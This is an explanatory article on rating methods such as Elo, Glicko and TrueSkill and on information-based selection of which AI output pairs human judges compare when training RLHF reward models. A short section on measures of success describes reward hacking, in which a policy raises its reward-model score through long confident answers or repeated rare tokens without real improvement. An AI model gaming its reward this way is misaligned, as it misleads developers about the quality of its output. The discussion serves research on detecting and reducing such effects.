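# Uncertainty-aware rating methods for choosing which AI outputs humans should compare

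## Comparisons, ratings and reward models

Uncertainty-aware rating methods use contest results to estimate how good each competitor is and how far off each estimate may be. Chess organisers and online games use them to rate players and decide who should play whom next. Developers of AI language models have a similar problem, because they train their models partly on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Each judgement takes time and costs money, and someone has to choose which two outputs to compare.

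This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), describes its usual three stages. Developers first train a language model on good answers that people have written, so that it learns to follow instructions. Next they collect comparisons, each of which is a judgement, by a person or an AI model standing in for one, of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a neural network that gives any prompt and response a score. In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, learns to write responses that score well.

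A comparison carries very little information. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which a user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The dataset records that the user preferred the Ramaphosa answer, but that choice alone does not show how strong the preference was, or whether the name or the caveat decided it. Developers accept this limitation because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct answer.

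However, Lambert (2025), whose textbook is also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that collecting these choices well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, sometimes millions. A small contract, at about $500,000, might run for six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. The choices are also noisy. Lambert reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered two answers so similar in content that a preference for either would be hard to justify.

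### From comparisons to scores

To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that A beats B a logistic function of the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Here r(A) is the rating of A, a number representing its quality. A rating difference of 0 gives even odds, a difference of 2.2 gives A a 90% chance, and 4.6 gives 99%. Only differences matter, so adding 100 to every rating changes no prediction, and a reward-model score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another score. Ernst Zermelo proposed this model for chess players in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it more than two decades later, according to *The Player Kernel* (Maystre, Kristof and colleagues, 2016).

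Chance affects chess results because players have good and bad days, but a written answer stays the same each time it is judged. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that would still justify using the Bradley–Terry formula for written answers. The assumptions are that every response has a fixed true worth, every judge adds a personal bias to each response, and the judge picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model, whose curve looks much the same. Both versions make the strong assumption that all judges share a single underlying scale of worth.

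Another, more practical difference from chess is that reward-model datasets contain few comparisons per response. Sun and colleagues cite a count of more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare AI models. Each model had appeared in over 26,000 comparisons on average, which is plenty for giving each its own rating. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate ratings takes at least on the order of N log N.

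The way out is to compute the rating from features of the text. A language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers (4,096 of them for the smallest LLaMA model), and a small final layer turns the list into one score. Training adjusts the network to make this loss small, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.11 if the network gave the judge's actual choice a 90% chance, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 2.30 if it gave 10%. When the features stay fixed and only the final layer learns, this is logistic regression on the difference between two lists of features. A single comparison therefore shifts the scores of many responses that no judge has seen. A chess game doesn't change the ratings of absent players in this way unless the rating model includes what players have in common. The best pair to send to a judge may therefore be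 one whose own scores don't matter to anyone.

Once the reward model exists, it replaces the judges. Developers train the policy to make this quantity large on average:

r(prompt, response) − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for its responses have moved from those of the model it started as. A larger β keeps the policy closer to that starting model, which leaves it less room to increase its reward. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and without it the policy may drift towards responses that exploit weaknesses in the scoring. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it is based on the same Bradley–Terry formula.

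### Elo as a running update

The physicist Arpad Elo developed his chess rating system in the early 1960s, long before anyone trained a reward model, but its update rule is a close relative of the loss above. Suppose A beats B, and the ratings had given A a chance p of winning. Then

r(A) goes up by K(1 − p), and r(B) goes down by K(1 − p),

where K is a constant that the organisers choose. With K at 32, a win between equals moves 16 points. A favourite with a 90% chance gains only 3.2 points by winning and drops 28.8 by losing. (Chess stretches the scale so that 400 points mean odds of ten to one, which changes the units and nothing else.)

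Bradley–Terry gives A's win the probability p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), and the slope of log p with respect to r(A) is 1 − p. After each game, Elo therefore moves each rating by a fixed multiple of the slope, in the direction that makes the observed result more probable, and does not use that game again. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti, 2024) describes this as stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size. Elo's first version used a normal curve instead of the logistic one, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) notes that the rule is not an exact gradient step for that curve. The paper adds that practically everyone now uses the logistic form.

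Elo estimates strength well for such a simple method. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) shows that its predicted win rates are right on average for every player who appears often enough, even if an adversary arranges the results, provided the ratings do not grow too large. The ratings never settle, because K, which sets the size of each update, never shrinks. But Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti prove that in a capped version of Elo, a player's average rating over time comes close to the true value.

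Elo does not record how certain a rating is. If a newcomer rated 1500 after one game plays a veteran rated 1500 after five hundred, their ratings move by equal amounts in opposite directions. It would make more sense to move the newcomer's rating a long way and the veteran's hardly at all. The statistician Mark Glickman called this the system's "fundamental weakness" in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (2000), and his own systems add a rating deviation, an error bar on each player's rating. The missing information also limits selection rules, the procedures that decide which pair goes to a judge next, because Elo ratings can be used to estimate how close a match will be but not how much anyone would learn from it.

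### Why even odds are informative

How much does one comparison reveal about the difference between two ratings? Call the difference d, so that A wins with probability p = σ(d), and let y be 1 if A wins and 0 if B does. The log-probability of the result is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p).

On the logistic curve, p changes with d at the rate p(1 − p). The slope of the log-probability with respect to d is therefore y − p, the gap between the actual result and the ratings' prediction. The second derivative is −p(1 − p), whichever way the result went. Statisticians call the size of this curvature the Fisher information. The larger it is, the more steeply the log-probability falls on both sides of the best estimate, and the narrower the range of values of d that explain the data about equally well.

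The information one comparison gives about the difference between two outputs' ratings is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first output is preferred. It peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9. Information adds up over repeated comparisons, and the standard error of the estimated difference is at least about one over the square root of the total.

| Chance that the better item wins | Information per comparison | Comparisons needed to match one at even odds | Approximate standard error after 100 comparisons |
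|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 25 | 1.0 |

Comparing two outputs with expected win odds of 70:30 is nearly as informative as comparing two that are evenly matched. Comparisons are wasted mainly on lopsided pairs, where the winner is easy to predict.

Sending judges only the closest pairs has two problems. The true p is unknown, so a selection rule has to use the current estimate, which is least reliable when data are scarce. Also, p(1 − p) does not reflect what earlier comparisons have already established. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives a formula that does, in which the value of a comparison is log(1 + p(1 − p)v) and v is the current variance of the estimated difference. Under this formula, comparing a near-tie, a pair whose two items are about equally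 good, becomes less useful as it becomes clearer that the pair is a near-tie. For a pair at even odds that judges have already compared many times, with v = 0.01, the value is 0.0025. For a pair at 90:10 about which little is known, with v = 1, it is 0.086, more than thirty times as much.

### Doubt that more labels can remove

The outcome of a comparison can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, and more comparisons can reduce it. Judgement noise is the unpredictability in the judge's choice that would remain after any number of comparisons; machine-learning papers usually call it aleatoric uncertainty. Nguyen, Destercke and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Sampling*, conjecture that epistemic uncertainty is the better guide to which label to request next.

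An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same data, typically from different random starting points, whose disagreement serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Suppose ten reward models each predict the chance that a judge will prefer response A to response B. If all ten give 0.5, they agree that the judgment is equally likely to go either way, and if they are right, another label would add little information. Now suppose five of them give 0.1 and five give 0.9. The average is still 0.5, but the variance of the predictions is 0.16, since every model is 0.4 away from the average. Half of the models must be badly wrong, and a label would help to settle which half.

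A yes-or-no outcome with average probability 0.5 has a total variance of 0.25. This is the sum of noise, which is the average of p(1 − p) over the models, and disagreement, which is the variance of p between the models. For the ten models that agree, noise is 0.25 and disagreement is 0, while for the ten that are divided, noise is 0.09 and disagreement is 0.16. A selection rule that uses only the average prediction would rate the two pairs as equally worth asking about.

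What counts as noise also depends on the model's inputs. Suppose half of all judges always prefer the shorter answer and the other half always prefer the longer one. Every judge is consistent, but a reward model that isn't given the judge's identity can do no better than 0.5, however many comparisons it is trained on. If the judge's identity is an input, the model can learn most of what was noise. Lambert lists as an open question whether to treat disagreement between annotators as noise or as signal.

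### Expected information gain

The standard way to put a value on a comparison before making it is its expected information gain: how much the result should change the estimated ratings, averaged over the possible results. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, start from this definition:

gain = H(θ | D) − average over y of H(θ | D, y).

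θ stands for the unknown ratings, or for the parameters of the reward model, D for the comparisons made so far and y for the result of the new one. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. Taken literally the formula is close to useless for a large model. It asks for the entropy of an enormous set of parameters, and for a fresh round of fitting for every candidate pair and every possible result. Houlsby and colleagues use the fact that the same quantity has a second form:

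gain = H(y | D) − average over θ of H(y | θ).

Every entropy in the formula is now that of a yes-or-no answer, which is quick to compute. The formula subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual models from the uncertainty of their combined prediction. The difference is large when each model is nearly certain but the combined prediction is near even odds, which means the models disagree. Houlsby and colleagues named the method after this disagreement.

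For the ten models that agree, the combined prediction and each model's prediction all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is zero. For the ten that are divided, the combined prediction also has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's prediction has only 0.47, so the gain is 0.53 bits. The original definition also gives 0.53 bits. Before the label, the two groups of models are equally credible. If the judge prefers A, the group that predicted 0.9 becomes nine times as credible as the other, and the uncertainty about which group is right drops from 1 bit to 0.47. If a second judge also prefers A, the odds become 81 to 1.

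Leaving out the subtracted term gives a simpler rule, which selects the pair whose label is hardest to predict. Houlsby and colleagues warn that such a rule can repeatedly select cases where the answer is just noisy. Another simple rule ranks pairs by the spread of the ensemble's scores. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) offers this and information gain as alternatives, both computed from the same ensemble. Neither measure detects mistakes that all the models share, which can happen when they are trained on the same data. Where they all agree on a wrong answer, the computed gain is close to zero even though a label would be very useful.

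### Three measures of success

Sample efficiency is the quality that a method reaches for a given number of comparisons. The natural baseline is to choose the same number of pairs at random. If a selection rule needs 600 comparisons to reach the quality that random choice reaches with 1,000, it uses 40% fewer labels. The Stanford slides give a possible saving of 80% of annotation cost, which is an ambitious target. Each evaluation needs to define "quality", since a reward model that predicts judges' choices better will not always train a better policy. Counting labels also ignores how long each one takes, and a near-tie may well take a judge longer than an easy pair.

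Calibration is how closely stated probabilities or error bars match what happens. To check probabilities, one groups the pairs for which the model gave roughly the same prediction and counts how often the favourite won. If the favourite was supposed to win 80% of the time and won 70%, that group is off by 0.1. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps over all groups, weighted by group size. Calibration is different from accuracy. If the order within pairs is random, a model that answers 0.5 to everything is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling which output is better.

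Error bars are harder to check. A 95% interval should contain the true rating 95% of the time, but nobody can look up the true rating of a paragraph. Good calibration of the average prediction also doesn't show that the epistemic uncertainty behind it is accurate. Suppose judges split evenly on some group of pairs. An ensemble whose members all predict 0.5 passes the calibration check, but so does one whose members disagree widely and average 0.5, even though that disagreement does not correspond to anything in the judges.

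Reward hacking occurs when a policy in training raises its reward-model score without improving by the standard the score is meant to represent. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and rare tokens (fragments of text) that a policy repeats because they happen to raise the score. Usually, real quality improves with the score for a while, then stalls and declines while the score keeps rising. Detecting this requires a second standard that the policy did not train on, such as fresh human judgements. A reward model is more resistant to reward hacking if the policy can move further from its starting point before real quality declines.

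Better-chosen comparisons could plausibly help here, because optimising a policy for reward moves it towards unusual responses, where the reward model has little training data and its errors are largest. But these comparisons can only correct errors caused by missing data. If the judges favour long and confident answers, more of their comparisons will train the reward model to score such answers higher too.

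## Glicko and information-based pairing in chess

Mark Glickman devised Glicko in the mid-1990s because Elo doesn't measure how certain each rating is. Glicko gives every player a rating on the familiar chess scale and a rating deviation (RD), which is the standard deviation of that estimate. In *Glicko-Boost*, his notes on a later extension, Glickman calls the RD Glicko's main innovation. If a player is rated 1850 with an RD of 50, there is about a 95% probability that their true strength is between 1750 and 1950. A newcomer starts at 1500 with an RD of 350, which gives a much wider range of 800 to 2200.

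Glicko approximates a Bayesian calculation, which starts with a probability distribution over each player's strength (the prior), then updates it with game results to get the posterior. According to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025), the underlying model assumes that results follow the Bradley–Terry formula and that players' abilities drift at random over time. Glicko approximates each player's distribution by a bell curve, with the rating as its centre and the RD as its width. Chess federations, online platforms and gaming leagues now widely use systems of this kind. In November 2025, the International Correspondence Chess Federation published its current rating formula, which extends Glicko (ICCF, 2025).

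### How Glicko updates a rating

Organisers group games into rating periods and update everyone at the end of each one. Before counting the new games, they widen the RD to allow for the time that has passed:

RD at the start = √(RD² + c²t), up to a maximum of 350.

Here t is the number of rating periods since the player last competed, and c is a constant that sets how quickly the rating becomes less certain during that time. The formula uses squares because the variances of independent random changes add. For an RD of 50 to climb back to 350 after 100 idle periods, c has to be about 34.6, and ten idle periods would then raise the RD from 50 to 120. The quality of a written answer doesn't change over time, so anyone rating a fixed set of answers can set c to zero.

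Next comes a discount for opponents whose own ratings are uncertain:

g(RD) = 1 / √(1 + 3q²RD²/π²), where q = ln(10)/400 ≈ 0.00576.

The constant q converts chess points to the units of the Bradley–Terry formula. The discount g is 0.995 for an opponent with an RD of 30, so it hardly matters, but it falls to 0.724 at an RD of 300. It enters the player's expected score, E:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(r − r_opp)/400)).

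When g is 1, this is Elo's formula. A smaller g pulls the expected score towards one half. A 1500 player has an expected score of 0.24 against an opponent whose strength is certainly 1700, but 0.30 against one rated 1700 with an RD of 300, because that opponent may be much weaker than 1700.

The information from all the player's games in the period is then

1/d² = q² × the sum over games of g²E(1 − E).

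E(1 − E) is the information p(1 − p) that one comparison gives about a rating difference. Glicko multiplies it by g² because a result against a poorly known opponent reveals less about the player, and by q² to express it in chess points. The two updates are

RD′ = 1 / √(1/RD² + 1/d²),

r′ = r + q × RD′² × the sum over games of g(s − E),

where s is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The RD formula adds the information from the new games to what was already known. The rating formula is Elo's update with a different K for each player and opponent. An Elo K of 32 corresponds to an RD of about 75 after the games, if the opponents' ratings are precise. Players with larger RDs move faster than that, and players with smaller ones move more slowly.

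### Glickman's worked example

In Glickman's example, a player rated 1500 with an RD of 200 plays three games in one rating period. *Glicko Rating System* (Needham, 2013) reproduces the calculation in code, including the intermediate values for g and E shown here.

| Opponent's rating | Opponent's RD | g | Expected score | Result | Effect on the player's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 30 | 0.995 | 0.639 | Win | +47 |
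| 1550 | 100 | 0.953 | 0.432 | Loss | −54 |
| 1700 | 300 | 0.724 | 0.303 | Loss | −29 |

The player ends at 1464 with an RD of 151.4. For the same results, Elo with K = 32 would have subtracted only 10 points, and Glicko would have subtracted about 4 from a well-established player with an RD of 50. The game against the 1700 player contributed roughly half as much information as either of the other games, mostly because of the discount.

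The RD would have dropped to 151.4 whatever the three results had been, because its formula does not include the scores. This helps tournament planners, who can calculate how much a game will reduce a player's RD before it is played, but it is a drawback for calibration. If a player beats masters and loses to beginners, the RD shrinks just as quickly as it would after ordinary results against the same opponents, even though the rating or the model is clearly wrong.

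Glicko-2 is partly a response to this problem. Glicko uses a single constant, c, for how much every player's strength drifts, while Glicko-2 estimates a separate volatility for each player. After each rating period, an iterative calculation raises the volatility if the player's results differ from expectations by more than chance and the existing RD would explain. The higher volatility increases the RD before the new games are used to update the rating, so the rating moves further. Glickman explains that a run of inconsistent results can leave a player's RD larger than before, and that the RD falls again once the results settle.

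For ordinary results, Glicko-2 differs only slightly from Glicko. If the player in the example starts with a volatility of 0.06, or a drift of about 10 points per period, Glicko-2 also gives a rating of 1464, with an RD of 151.5. Glickman added volatility to handle sudden surges of skill, which written answers don't have. If a fixed answer kept getting inconsistent results, the more likely cause would be disagreement among the judges, which Glicko-2 would wrongly treat as a change in the answer.

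### What one game teaches

Suppose the 1500 player with an RD of 200 can play either of two opponents who are also rated 1500. One plays regularly and has an RD of 30, while the other has hardly played and has an RD of 300.

| Opponent | Player's RD after the game | Opponent's RD after the game | Player's gain from a win | Opponent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD 30 | 174 | 29.9 | 86 points | 2 points |
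| RD 300 | 185 | 242 | 71 points | 143 points |

A game against the regular makes the player's rating more precise than a game against the near-newcomer does, because the regular's strength is better known. But the regular's own rating barely changes, while a game against the near-newcomer reduces the uncertainty in both ratings. The two players' total variance (the sum of their squared RDs) falls nearly four times as much in the game against the near-newcomer, so whoever runs the pool should prefer that game, even if the player would not.

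Reliable opponents are also of limited use when the game is lopsided. Against a regular rated 1900 with an RD of 30, the player's RD would fall only to 190, which is higher than the 185 from playing the evenly rated near-newcomer.

Glicko supplies all the numbers for this reasoning, but it does not choose the pairings. It computes ratings from games that have already been played.

### Pairing a whole round

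Glickman studied how to choose pairings in separate work with the statistician Shane Jensen. In *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* (2005), they objected that most designs for paired comparisons had trouble using prior information, and that the pairing methods that did use it were often ad hoc. They treated pairing as a problem of Bayesian experimental design, which means choosing the experiment expected to provide the most information.

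Their model starts from a prior distribution p(θ) over the players' strengths θ. It assumes that the chance of one player beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A result y turns the prior into a posterior p(θ | y). The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(y) = the average of log[p(θ | y) / p(θ)], with θ drawn from the posterior.

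It is zero if the result changes nothing, and large if the result shifts probability to strengths that had seemed unlikely. The organiser doesn't know the result in advance, so the value of a pairing is the average over possible results, each weighted by its current probability:

expected gain = the sum over y of p(y) × KL(y).

This quantity equals the expected information gain. The logarithm splits into log p(θ | y) and −log p(θ). Averaged over θ and y, the first term is minus the expected entropy of the posterior. The second is the entropy of the prior, because averaging the posteriors over the possible results gives back the prior. Their sum is the uncertainty before the game minus the expected uncertainty after it.

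With normal priors and Bradley–Terry results, the information gain from a game involving the player with an RD of 200 is 0.17 bits against the regular and 0.35 bits against the near-newcomer. The game against the near-newcomer is therefore better by this measure as well as by the variances, though its advantage in information gain is about two to one.

Each round of a tournament must pair every player exactly once. Twenty players can meet in 190 games, but there are 654,729,075 ways to pair them all into a round of ten. Glickman and Jensen choose a round using maximum-weight perfect matching, an optimisation method from graph theory. Each player is a point, and each possible game is a line between two points, labelled with the game's expected gain. The algorithm finds the set of lines that touches every point exactly once and has the largest total gain, without trying every arrangement. Adding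 the gains is correct if the prior treats the players' strengths as independent, because nobody appears in two games.

Choosing the most informative game first, and then the most informative of those left, can yield less total information than choosing all the games together. Suppose four players have equal ratings, two with an RD of 300 and two with an RD of 30. The most informative single game is between the two high-RD players, at 0.40 bits, but it leaves the two low-RD players to play each other, which adds only 0.01 bits. If each high-RD player meets a low-RD player instead, both games are worth 0.29 bits, for a total of 0.57 rather than about 0.42.

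Someone buying judgements of AI outputs has more freedom than a tournament organiser because they don't have to include every response. They could leave out the two whose ratings are already well known. Matching is still useful when many judges work at the same time, because it prevents the same uncertain response from appearing in every pair in a batch.

Glickman and Jensen tested their method on simulated data against random pairing and the Swiss system, the usual format of chess tournaments. Führlich, Cseh and Lenzner (2021), in *Improving Ranking Quality and Fairness in Swiss-System Chess Tournaments*, report that the method compared favourably with both in tournaments of at least 16 rounds. They point out that almost all real Swiss chess tournaments have fewer than ten. Sixteen rounds for 100 items means 800 comparisons, with each item in 16 of them. That number is plausible for ranking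 100 AI models, but reward-model datasets have far fewer comparisons per response, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform on them.

### Swiss pairing

In a Swiss tournament, the number of rounds is fixed in advance, nobody is eliminated, and no two players meet twice. In each round, the organiser pairs players with equal or nearly equal scores. The format is a compromise between a knockout, which reveals little about anyone except the winner, and a round robin, in which everyone plays everyone. With 100 players, a nine-round Swiss takes 450 games, compared with 4,950 for a round robin.

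Players with equal scores in a Swiss tournament tend to be of similar strength, so the games should become closer as the tournament goes on, and close games are informative. The organiser only needs to count points and doesn't need a statistical model. But a score doesn't show how strong a player's opponents were or how much was already known about the player. If two evenly matched players with RDs of 30 have the same scores as two with RDs of 300, the organiser can't tell the pairs apart, even though the game between the players with RDs of 300 provides about forty times as many bits of information.

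*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), which deals with the statistics of judging work in pairs, groups Swiss scheduling with Glickman and Jensen's method as schemes that compare items of similar strength. This is true as far as it goes, but in Glickman and Jensen's method similar strength is only part of what makes a pair valuable. (Pairing on interim results can also make the final ratings look more reliable than they are, a problem that comes up with school essays.)

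The score alone leaves open who meets whom among players on equal points. FIDE, the International Chess Federation, has rules for this, and Führlich and colleagues compared several systems in simulated tournaments. They drew each player's true strength at random between 1400 and 2200, and gave the player an Elo rating that missed the truth by a typical 40 to 80 points. In a group of eight players numbered by rating, the systems work like this:

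| System | Pairs in a group of eight |
|---|---|
| Burstein | 1–8, 2–7, 3–6, 4–5 |
| Dutch | 1–5, 2–6, 3–7, 4–8 |
| Monrad | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |

Burstein produced final rankings closest to the players' true order. The Dutch system, the standard at major chess tournaments, did less well. Monrad, which pairs the players with the closest ratings, did worst, behind random pairing within the group. Führlich and colleagues attribute good rankings mainly to larger differences in strength between opponents.

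This seems to contradict the principle that close games are the most informative. The likely explanation is that Swiss tournaments rank players by total points and use opponents' strength only to break ties. When two nearly equal players meet, one usually gains a full point on the other, largely by luck. A rating model would treat that result as weak evidence of a large difference, but a points table counts it in full. Close pairs are a good choice only if the analysis accounts for who played whom.

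*SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for searching mathematical texts, used Swiss pairing, a method from chess tournaments, to choose which of 150 documents a language model should compare. The first round's pairs were random. Before each later round, the procedure shuffled documents with equal scores so that their original order would not keep influencing the pairings. It then worked upwards from the document with the fewest wins, pairing each one with the unpaired document closest in wins that it had not yet met. Because the procedure fixes one pair at a time, it can run out of permitted opponents and leave some documents unpaired for a round. Choosing all of a round's pairs together would avoid this whenever a complete pairing exists.

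### Ranking pictures with crowd workers

*Adaptive Polling for Information Aggregation* (Pfeiffer, Gao and colleagues, 2012) used Glickman and Jensen's tournament measure to choose questions for paid human judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker saw two pictures of dots and chose the one with more. The 12 pictures had between 318 and 469 dots each, too many to count, but their correct order was known.

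The method chose one pair at a time, so it needed no matching step. It repeated this cycle for every question:

1. Fit a strength for each picture to all the answers so far, using Thurstone's normal-curve model, and approximate the uncertainty by a joint bell curve.
2. For each of the 66 possible pairs, refit the model twice, once as if the next worker had chosen the first picture and once as if the worker had chosen the second.
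3. Measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each refitted bell curve and the current one, and average the two by how likely each answer is.
4. Ask the next worker about the pair with the largest average.

This takes 132 refits per question, which is manageable with 12 pictures and 11 unknown strengths. It also looks only one question ahead, so it ignores any benefit a pair would have only in combination with later questions.

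Pfeiffer and colleagues ran six trials with this rule and six with random pairs, each with 100 questions. The pairs varied widely in difficulty. On the curve fitted to all 1,200 answers, a worker had about a 51% chance of being right when the pictures differed by two dots, 67% when they differed by 26, and over 99% when comparing the pictures with the most and fewest dots.

After the same number of questions, the adaptive trials had less uncertainty left in their estimates (p = 0.01). That alone is weak evidence, because the rule chooses questions to reduce this uncertainty, and an overconfident method would also report little uncertainty. The adaptive trials also had better log scores (p = 0.016), although their scores varied widely. This result is more convincing because the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density that the estimated bell curve gives to the true strengths,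 falls sharply when the estimates are confident but wrong. In the one adaptive trial that Pfeiffer and colleagues show in detail, the final order was right except for two swaps of neighbouring pictures, one pair with 381 and 383 dots and the other with 344 and 355.

Workers in the adaptive trials gave fewer correct answers (p = 0.005) because the rule sent them harder pairs. Workers were paid five cents per answer, plus a five-cent bonus if it was correct, so the extra mistakes reduced bonus payments by an average of 10% per trial. Preference labelling would not produce this saving because it has no answer key for awarding bonuses. The better estimate from the same number of questions could carry over, but Pfeiffer and colleagues did not calculate how many labels it would save.

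The experiment also suited the method because the normal-curve model fitted the workers' answers well. The model assumes that all workers are equally well informed and make independent mistakes, which Pfeiffer and colleagues note may not hold elsewhere. Even with dots, workers slightly favoured the picture on the right, choosing the left one only about 40% of the time when the two were nearly equal. The experimenters had randomised which picture appeared on which side, so this bias did not favour any particular picture. Chess organisers take a similar precaution by balancing how often each player has the white pieces.

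## TrueSkill in online games and machine translation

Microsoft Research built TrueSkill to rate players on Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service, and match them with suitable opponents. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel explain in *TrueSkill* (2006) that online games raise two problems that chess doesn't. Many results are for teams, but matchmaking needs a rating for each player, and many games have more than two sides. TrueSkill tracks the uncertainty in each player's rating, as Glicko does with its rating deviation. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University later used TrueSkill to choose which machine translation systems people should compare, a task much closer than matchmaking to collecting human judgements for a reward model.

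### Skill as a bell curve

TrueSkill describes each player's skill by a bell curve whose mean μ is the best estimate and whose standard deviation σ is the error bar. On Xbox Live, a newcomer starts with a μ of 25 and a σ of 8.33. A player's performance in each game varies around their skill with a standard deviation β of 4.17. The player with the higher performance wins, unless the two performances are close enough to count as a draw. This is Thurstone's normal-curve model with an error bar added to each rating. A player whose skill is β points above the opponent's wins about 76% of the time.

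The update after a win starts from the variance of the difference between the two performances, which includes both luck on the day and doubt about the players' skills:

c² = 2β² + σ²(winner) + σ²(loser).

Leaving draws aside, the winner's lead before the game, in units of c, is

t = (μ(winner) − μ(loser)) / c.

Let φ(t) be the height of the standard bell curve at t, and Φ(t) the area to its left. Φ(t) is also the chance that the ratings had given to the actual result. Two numbers then set the size of the update:

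v = φ(t) / Φ(t) and w = v(v + t).

The winner's μ goes up by vσ²/c and the loser's goes down by vσ²/c, each with the player's own σ². Each player's new variance is

σ′² = σ² × (1 − wσ²/c²).

The factor v measures how surprising a result is. It is 0.80 after an even game, 0.06 if a 98% favourite wins and 2.4 if that favourite loses. The update multiplies v by σ², so the least certain ratings change most, as in Glicko. In the documentation of the Python package *TrueSkill*, Lee (2018) gives the example of one newcomer beating another. With a small allowance for draws, the winner's rating rises from 25 to 29.4 and the loser's falls from 25 to 20.6, while both players' σ drops from 8.33 to 7.17.

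In TrueSkill, the error bar (σ) shrinks most after an upset, whereas in Glicko it shrinks by the same amount whatever the result. Suppose players rated 30 and 20 meet, each with a σ of 3. If the favourite wins, each rating moves by 0.2 points and σ falls to 2.93. If the favourite loses, each rating moves by 2.3 points and σ falls to 2.78. This is correct under the model, but as in Glicko, even a run of strange results reduces the estimated uncertainty.

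The exact distribution of a player's skill after a win is not quite a bell curve. TrueSkill approximates it with a bell curve that has the same mean and variance, then uses that curve as the starting point for the next game without revisiting earlier ones. It also increases σ slightly before each game, as Glicko does before each rating period.

A single game gives TrueSkill more information when it has many players. In an example from Microsoft Research, eight newcomers play one free-for-all game. The uncertainty (σ) falls from 8.3 to 5.7 for the players who finish first and last, and to 4.9 for the two in the middle, because those two have both beaten and lost to several others.

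### Match quality

Xbox Live scores a possible match by how likely it is to end in a draw. The difference between the two performances follows a bell curve with mean μa − μb and variance c². A draw requires a difference close to zero, so if the draw margin is narrow, the chance of one is proportional to the height of this curve at zero:

(1/√(2πc²)) × exp(−(μa − μb)²/2c²).

The height is greatest when the means are equal and both σs are zero, which leaves a variance of 2β². Dividing by that maximum gives a score between 0 and 1:

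match quality = √(2β²/c²) × exp(−(μa − μb)²/2c²), where c² = 2β² + σa² + σb².

The exponential falls as the means move apart. The square root falls as either σ grows, so uncertainty about a player lowers the score even when the means are equal. The table shows the formula's results with the default settings and the expected information gain under the same model, ignoring draws.

| Pair | σ of each | Favourite's predicted chance | Match quality | Expected information gain |
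|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two newcomers, equal means | 8.33 and 8.33 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.54 bits |
| Newcomer and veteran, equal means | 8.33 and 1 | 50% | 0.57 | 0.41 bits |
| Two veterans, equal means | 1 and 1 | 50% | 0.97 | 0.025 bits |
| Two veterans, 7.5 points apart | 1 and 1 | 89% | 0.45 | 0.014 bits |

Among the three pairs with equal means, match quality ranks the games in reverse order of how much information they would provide. A game between two veterans has more than twice the match quality of a game between two newcomers, but the newcomers' game would provide about twenty times as much information. The newcomers' game has the same match quality as a lopsided game between veterans, which would provide little information.

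The formula makes sense for the players. Two newcomers with equal means may turn out to be a beginner and an expert. Half of all such pairs are at least eight points apart in true skill, which gives the better player at least a 91% chance of winning. Two veterans with equal means will almost certainly have a close game.

Herbrich and colleagues nevertheless wrote that the goals of matchmaking and of finding the most informative matches are "aligned", because the quality of a match depends on how unpredictable it is. Microsoft Research makes a similar point when calculating how many games a player needs, but it assumes that the better player always wins. Under this assumption, a result is hard to predict only when the players' skills are uncertain, so every unpredictable game is informative. When luck also affects results, a game can be unpredictable because the players are already known to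 be equally skilled, and its result then reveals little about their skills.

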